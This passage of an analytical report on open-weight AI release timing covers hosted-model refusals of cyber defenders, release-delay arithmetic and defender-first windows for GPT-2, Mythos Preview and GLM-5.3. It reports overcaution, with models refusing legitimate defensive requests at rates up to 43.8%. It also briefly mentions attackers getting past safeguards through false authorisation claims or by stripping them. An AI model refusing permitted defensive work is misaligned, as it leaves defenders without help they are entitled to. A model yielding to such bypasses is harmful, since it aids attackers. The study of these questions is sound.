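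The team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Because the team ran the model itself, the stolen credentials in the records never left the company.

The case shows that safeguards on hosted models can block a legitimate defender during an emergency and that an open model can do the work instead, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Commey notes that nobody ran the same records through different models under matched conditions, so GLM-5.2's contribution is unknown. Hugging Face, unlike an ordinary defender, also has its own servers and AI specialists. The attackers were models inside OpenAI, so the case provides no evidence about how fast outside attackers find substitutes.

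This example is even weaker evidence about the timing of a release. GLM-5.2 came out only 23 days before the attack began. If Z.AI had published it two months later, Hugging Face would have had to try an older open model, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro. If that model could have done the analysis, the release of GLM-5.2 did not make this benefit available any sooner.

There are remedies other than publishing weights. Hugging Face said the incident was no argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a tested model ready on their own machines. Commey adds that such a model need not be public, and that providers could offer an emergency mode for responders whose identity they have checked. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, but announced this only on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem for security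 chiefs, warned in a post for the training organisation SANS against treating an exception process as a fallback.

### How often hosted models refuse defenders

The closest available measure of how often models refuse defenders comes from a student competition. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reports that three models refused 12.2% of the 2,390 requests that students had written while defending live systems against professional attackers. The overall rate hides higher rates for some tasks, at 18.9% for responding to incidents, 34.3% for analysing malicious software and 43.8% for making systems harder to attack.

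Even at the lower of these rates, refusals can stop a long job. If a model refused each request independently with a probability of 18.9%, it would answer ten in a row only about 12% of the time. Real refusals tend to cluster on similar requests, so this is only a rough guide. A person can reword a refused request, but an automated agent may stop.

The models did not refuse any of the requests about analysing logs. Hugging Face's experience was different, but its logs were full of working attack code, so the safeguards probably treated its requests more like malware analysis. The study is dated, because it tested only models from 2024. One of them, the open-weight Llama 3.3, refused 6.6% of requests, compared with 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An open-weight model can therefore still refuse requests, though users can retrain it not to.

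Models refused students who said they were authorised more often (21.8%) than students who did not (11.6%). The hacker in Uren's account made the same claim to newer models and it worked. A provider that relies on what users say about themselves can turn away defenders and admit attackers, so the identity checks in trusted access programmes matter.

### What nobody has measured

Commey lists six quantities that the model needs and that nobody has measured. For some of them there is at least indirect evidence.

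| Unmeasured quantity | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|
| How long skilled attackers take to get a substitute by any route | Lags between open and closed models, which don't cover theft or private development |
| How long different defenders take to get and legally use a substitute, and at what cost | Individual cases such as ENISA's |
| How long it takes to turn access into working protection | Records of software fixes, mostly from large organisations |
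| How many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do | Forum posts and single cases such as the hacker who broke into 14 companies |
| How much extra protection comes from having more defenders involved, and whether attack or defence is cheaper | No direct measurement |
| How often providers block legitimate defenders, how long an exception takes, and whether sensitive data can stay in-house | Refusal rates for 2024 models and the Hugging Face incident |

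Casual misuse had the largest effect on how often controlled access won, so the fourth quantity is probably the best one to measure first. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking part of it indirectly, through prices. Some forum users sell fake nude images made with AI models whose safeguards they have removed or bypassed, and changes in their prices could indicate how hard the safeguards are for ordinary users to get around. If a comparable market developed for hacking, a sharp fall in prices after an open-weight release would suggest that the release had given casual attackers something they could not easily get before.

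## Choosing a release date

Each extra month that the developer of Model X waits before publishing delays wide availability by less, on average, than the month before, because a rival is more likely to have published a substitute by then. If the developer commits to waiting three months, the capability becomes widely available after three months or when a rival publishes, whichever comes first, so the average delay is less than three months.

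### What a wait buys

If the mean time until a rival publishes is m months and the arrival rate is constant, committing to wait w months delays wide availability by m × (1 − e^(−w/m)) on average. Model X has an 80% chance of facing rivals who take four months on average and a 20% chance that neither publishes, in which case the mean is 24 months. For a three-month wait, the average delay is:

**0.8 × 4 × (1 − e^(−3/4)) + 0.2 × 24 × (1 − e^(−3/24)) = 1.69 + 0.56 ≈ 2.3 months**

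| Committed wait | Chance that no rival has published by then | Average delay | Months the release still advances the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 55% | 2.3 months | 5.7 |
| 6 months | 33% | 3.5 months | 4.5 |
| 12 months | 16% | 4.9 months | 3.1 |

The first three months of waiting buy 2.3 months of delay, while the last six months of a one-year wait buy only 1.4.

A delay postpones benefits as well as harms. At the earlier figures of $5 million of harm and $2 million of benefit a month, publishing Model X at once causes $24 million of net harm, and publishing after three months causes about $17 million. If the monthly benefit were $7 million instead, publishing at once would produce $16 million of net benefit, and waiting three months would reduce that to about $11.5 million. The number of months advanced determines the size of the net effect, but whether the release is harmful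 or beneficial overall depends on whether monthly harm exceeds monthly benefit.

If the monthly figures never change, the developer should either publish the model immediately or hold it back until somebody else publishes. A limited wait makes sense only if defences are improving, the developer expects to learn something, or waiting itself has drawbacks.

### When to stop waiting

Some costs of waiting continue even after a rival has published. The developer may be losing income from customers who want this particular model, for example. A developer that fixes its release date in advance pays these costs every month until that date, but the extra month prevents harm only if no rival has published yet. It should therefore keep moving the date back as long as:

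**chance that no rival has published × (monthly harm − monthly benefit) > monthly cost of waiting**

The benefit on the left is what any equivalent open model would provide. A reviewer who also counted it as a loss from waiting would set the release date too early.

Suppose a month of wide availability does $10 million of net harm and a month of waiting costs $3 million. The developer should stop waiting when the chance that no rival has published falls to 30%, which for Model X happens after about 6.7 months. If waiting cost more than $10 million a month, the developer should publish immediately. If selling hosted access in the meantime cut the cost of waiting to $1 million a month, the best time to publish would be after about 18.6 months, although rivals could then train on the hosted model's answers and catch up sooner.

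This rule suits a developer that cannot change its plans. A developer that can publish as soon as a rival does pays the $3 million only in months when waiting also prevents $10 million of net harm, so it should keep waiting until a rival publishes. If it stuck to its original date, it would ignore what it learns while waiting. If nobody has published after six months, releasing Model X would make the capability widely available 13.3 months sooner on average, compared with eight months at the start.

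When defences are improving, a limited wait can be justified even if waiting costs nothing. If the harm from Model X starts at $5 million a month and falls by 8% a month, the developer should publish after 11 months, when the harm drops below the $2 million benefit. Rivals' plans don't affect that date, because a rival's release would end both the harm and the benefit of waiting, but they do matter once waiting has a cost. If waiting costs $500,000 a month, the best release date is earlier, at about five months. None of this applies to defenders who start work only after a release, because waiting would not make them better prepared.

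### Waiting to learn

Because a developer cannot withdraw published weights, information is more valuable before a release than after it.

Suppose a month of wide availability is equally likely to do $10 million of net harm or $12 million of net good, and a three-month test would show which. Publishing Model X at once has an expected value of $8 million, because it brings wide availability forward by eight months, each worth $1 million on average. If the developer tests first and publishes only after a good result, the expected value is about $34 million (a 50% chance of 5.7 months at $12 million each). Testing first is worth about $26 million more, minus the cost of the test, even though publishing at once has a positive expected value.

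If the developer could recall the weights, publishing at once and withdrawing the model after a bad result would be worth about $37 million, slightly more than testing first. The argument for testing first depends on the release being irreversible and on the developer being willing to act on a bad result. Testing first would still be worth about $20 million if the test missed half of the dangerous cases.

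In July 2025, OpenAI delayed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, citing safety concerns, according to *Beyond the Binary*. Before releasing the model, gpt-oss, the following month, OpenAI tested how dangerous it became when fine-tuned for harm. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, ran a similar test on its open-weight model Inkling. It trained versions that complied with harmful requests and found that they offered no new help with weapons or hacking compared with existing open models.

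Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* recommends choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. One intermediate option is letting users fine-tune a model on the developer's own servers, where the developer can still monitor them and revoke access. Thinking Machines runs such a service, so it has a commercial interest in this option. But the option does reduce what users lose by waiting for the weights, because many could adapt the model to their needs in the meantime.

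### Giving defenders a head start

The idea of a defender-first window comes from software security. In *Optimal policy for software vulnerability disclosure* (2008), Arora, Telang and Xu modelled how long a coordinator should keep a newly found flaw secret while the software's maker prepares a patch. As Landolt and colleagues summarise the result, the best policy is a deadline that leaves enough time to write the patch but is short enough to make the maker hurry. The industry settled on 90 days, with a possible extension of 30.

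This works if attackers don't already know about the flaw, the maker can patch it before attackers find it, and users install the patch before attackers can use it to work out the flaw. AI makes all three conditions harder to meet. A model release has a similar problem, since attackers may get an equivalent model from somebody else before defenders have finished.

Commey gives a formula for the chance that defenders finish before attackers find a substitute and before the window closes:

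**chance = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))**

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish deploying protection, λ is the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, and τ is the length of the window. The first part is the chance that defenders would finish first if there were no time limit. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

In Commey's example, defenders take two years on average (μ = 0.5 a year) and attackers take three months (λ = 4 a year). With a one-year window, defenders have only an 11% chance of finishing first. Extending the window forever would barely help, because attackers would still finish first eight times out of nine.

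For Model X, suppose defenders need three months on average to deploy their protection. The reviewer can apply the formula to the case where the rivals publish and to the case where they don't, then take the weighted average of the two results.

| Average deployment time | Window | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 50% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 60% |
| 3 months | Unlimited | 63% |
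| 6 weeks | 3 months | 71% |

Halving the time it takes to deploy patches helps defenders more than extending the window indefinitely. A developer with money to spend on protection should therefore consider paying for engineers to test and distribute patches before considering a longer window.

The formula describes one typical deployment and assumes that the defenders who receive the model never leak it. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes a planned window that ended early. Stability AI intended to offer its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

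### The calculation behind a 168-day window

Landolt and colleagues estimated how long a window should be by modelling a contest between a defender and an attacker. Each week, the defender can try to find a flaw, write a patch, test it or ship it. The attacker can try to find a flaw, turn it into a working attack or use that attack, and can also work backwards from a patch the defender has shipped. The chance that a step succeeds depends on which generation of model each side has. They assumed that users take nine weeks to install a shipped patch, based on the software sector's average of about 63 days to fix a flaw.

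The laboratory chooses the window that gives the defender the best result after subtracting a penalty for each week of delay. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, with two flaws to fix, the best window was 24 weeks. Compared with releasing the model to everyone immediately, this reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27.

The benefit came from the difference between the two sides' models. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview together, the defender was hardly better off, and attacks became more frequent. A better model helps both sides work faster, but the defender has more steps to complete and users don't install patches any sooner.

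The 168-day figure is much less certain than this general point. Landolt and colleagues had no direct measurements of how often each step succeeds, so they asked GPT-5.1 to estimate the probabilities from benchmark results while playing five different security experts. They then varied the estimates to reflect disagreement between the five. With one flaw, giving defenders early access was the best choice in 95% of 150 trials. But all five experts were the same model, so they may share errors that don't show up as disagreement. The median window in those trials was only 12 weeks, so going from one flaw to two doubled the recommended window, and real products can have hundreds of flaws.

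Landolt and colleagues also chose the penalty for delay. They set it at 0.05 a week, on a scale where 1 is the damage from a week of attacks on an unpatched flaw. They took this value from the range in which a limited window beats both extremes in a test case, which made a limited window the likely answer. With this value, a 24-week delay improves the defender's result by 3.48 and carries a penalty of 1.2. If the penalty were above 0.145 a week, the 24-week window would be worse than immediate release, though a shorter one might still be better. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that the recommended length depends on the penalty they chose.

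The model also assumes that attackers stay one generation behind until the laboratory releases its own AI model. But a 168-day window lasts about five and a half months, and AISI puts open models' lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, so attackers could easily have an open substitute before the window ends.

This nearly happened with Mythos Preview. A 168-day window starting with its announcement on 7 April 2026 would have ended on 22 September, and Z.AI had planned to publish the weights of GLM-5.3 about 25 days earlier. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in Z.AI's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Claude Mythos 5, a later model in the same line as Mythos Preview, at finding and confirming vulnerabilities (84.5% to 83.8%), but much lower at exploiting them (54.4% to 78.0%). GLM-5.3 would therefore have given attackers a partial substitute before the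 window closed.

For Model X, there is a 64% chance that a rival publishes within 168 days, so defenders would have the model to themselves for about 3.4 months on average instead of 5.5. Commey proves that if a head start for defenders is the only benefit of a window and every delay does some harm, the best window shrinks towards zero as attackers get faster at finding substitutes.

Commey's own model includes other benefits of waiting and favours a window of 1.72 years at its baseline settings. That is almost four times 168 days and close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed. Commey warns against treating the figure as a recommendation. Both models support giving defenders some head start, but a developer can't use either to determine how long it should be.

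### GPT-2's nine months

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019. The smallest, with 124 million parameters, came out in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August. The largest, with 1.5 billion, came out in November, 264 days after OpenAI announced GPT-2.

OpenAI used the time to learn about GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three versions on a ten-point scale. The average rose from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 for the 774-million version, but only to 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI said this small increase made it more inclined to publish the largest version. Other partners showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector identified about 95% of the largest version's text, a rate OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone.

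OpenAI also watched what people did with the smaller versions. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported that people on public forums had discussed misusing GPT-2, but found no sign of anyone building tools to do so. They cautioned that governments and skilled criminals would be harder to observe. Releasing smaller versions first is also less informative when only the largest version has a dangerous ability, since nobody can misuse that ability until the largest version is released.

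OpenAI's 264-day wait to release the largest version of GPT-2 probably delayed wide availability of its capabilities by much less than that. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though it knew of no public release as large as its largest version. By November, other developers had released larger models. OpenAI still kept to its schedule, to give the field an example of a complete staged release. If those larger models were adequate substitutes, the last part of the wait was useful only for setting that example.

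Opinions differed on the precedent's value. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had also released a language model in stages, praised the gradual approach but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that developers would need examples of how to handle riskier research and somebody had to create them.

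### Early access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview, Project Glasswing, was much closer to a true defender-first window, because the participants used the model to repair their own software. Mozilla is the best-documented participant. Its *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) reports that Firefox 150, released two weeks after Anthropic announced the model, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. Earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes.

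This is strong evidence that early access can quickly help a capable defender. It does not show that Mythos Preview was twelve times as good as Opus 4.6, because Mozilla may also have worked harder or improved its methods between the two projects. It also does not show how many attacks the fixes prevented, since attackers might never have found most of the flaws.

Mozilla says that an elite human researcher could have found all of the bugs, and it argues that software like Firefox has a finite number of defects. If so, a developer could end a window when further searches stop finding serious flaws, instead of guessing a date. But Mozilla has an experienced security team that dropped other work to deal with the findings. A volunteer who maintains a small software library in their spare time would take much longer, and thousands of other products may use that library.

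The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that only a handful of organisations had access to Mythos when Firefox 150 came out. Most defenders had therefore not yet had a head start.

Z.AI's window for GLM-5.3 was far shorter. On 14 August it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, during which only selected security partners could use the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks may be enough for additional safety tests, but it is too short for most repairs. If deploying protection takes three months on average, at a constant rate, only about 14% of defenders would finish in that time.

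Z.ai did give defenders other help by opening a public record of 2,436 vulnerabilities across 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Maintainers still had to write patches, and users had to install them.

### A date or a condition?

A fixed release date is easy to check, and defenders know exactly how long they have. In Arora, Telang and Xu's model, the deadline makes the software maker hurry. But an open-weight release with a fixed date goes ahead even if defenders aren't ready.

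Commey therefore recommends tying public release to specific achievements, such as tested patches, protection for the open-source components that other software relies on, and help for organisations that can't deploy a fix themselves. Thinking Machines also argues that early access should not lead automatically to open weights, but it has not yet specified what evidence would justify moving a model from one stage to the next. Without such criteria, a developer could justify almost any release date.

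Tying release to a condition instead of a fixed date can shorten the wait considerably. Suppose the developer of Model X will publish when defenders finish deploying their protection, when a rival publishes a substitute, or after six months, whichever comes first. If deployment takes three months on average, defenders finish first 60% of the time, the same as with a fixed six-month window, but the average wait is 1.8 months instead of six. A rival publishes first in about 35% of cases, and the six months run out in the remaining 5%.

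This comparison assumes that defenders work equally fast under both policies and that the developer can tell when they have finished. Both assumptions are doubtful. Defenders who want more time could report slow progress, although the six-month limit prevents them from postponing the release indefinitely. A software maker may also know that it has shipped a patch without knowing how many customers have installed it. Sampling real systems would help measure installation.

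The developer should not be the only judge of whether defenders are ready. Commey points out that a company earning money from controlled access may wait too long, while one that wants other businesses to adopt its model may publish too soon. An outside reviewer could check defenders' readiness in either case.

Z.AI seems to have combined the two approaches for GLM-5.3. It announced a two-week delay, but Tse and colleagues, who include Z.AI staff, write that the company published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations. Because that condition concerns the developer's own work, it would not have delayed the release if the partners had found serious flaws that nobody had yet fixed.

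### What should reopen the decision

A release plan should list the events that would change it. Commey suggests four: another country's developers publish new weights, the cost of running models falls sharply, people remove a model's safeguards, or defenders fail to deploy promised protection. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests after any significant change to a model's training, its ability to use tools or how the developer plans to release it. Depending on the event, the release date should move earlier or later.

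| Event | Effect on the release date |
|---|---|
| A rival publishes an adequate substitute | Waiting no longer delays the capability, so the developer can publish if nothing else counts against it |
| Running costs fall | An older open model may become a substitute for the stated users, with the same effect |
| The developer's own weights leak | Waiting no longer keeps the model from attackers, and defenders need help at once |
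| People strip the safeguards from a similar model | Later, if the decision relied on those safeguards |
| Defenders miss their deployment targets | Later, up to the final date in the plan |
| A rival stops publishing weights | The release would bring the capability forward by more months, which strengthens whichever case was already stronger |
| The developer gives the model new tools or further training | No release until the developer has repeated the relevant tests |

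The developer should also decide who will watch for these events. A rival's release makes the news, but it is easy to miss a gradual fall in the price of rented chips or a compressed version of an old model that fits on cheaper hardware.

OpenAI's plan for GPT-2 covered only some of these possibilities. In August 2019, OpenAI said that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version or a partner's findings could change its plan to publish the largest version. It did not say what it would do if other developers published larger models first, as they later did.
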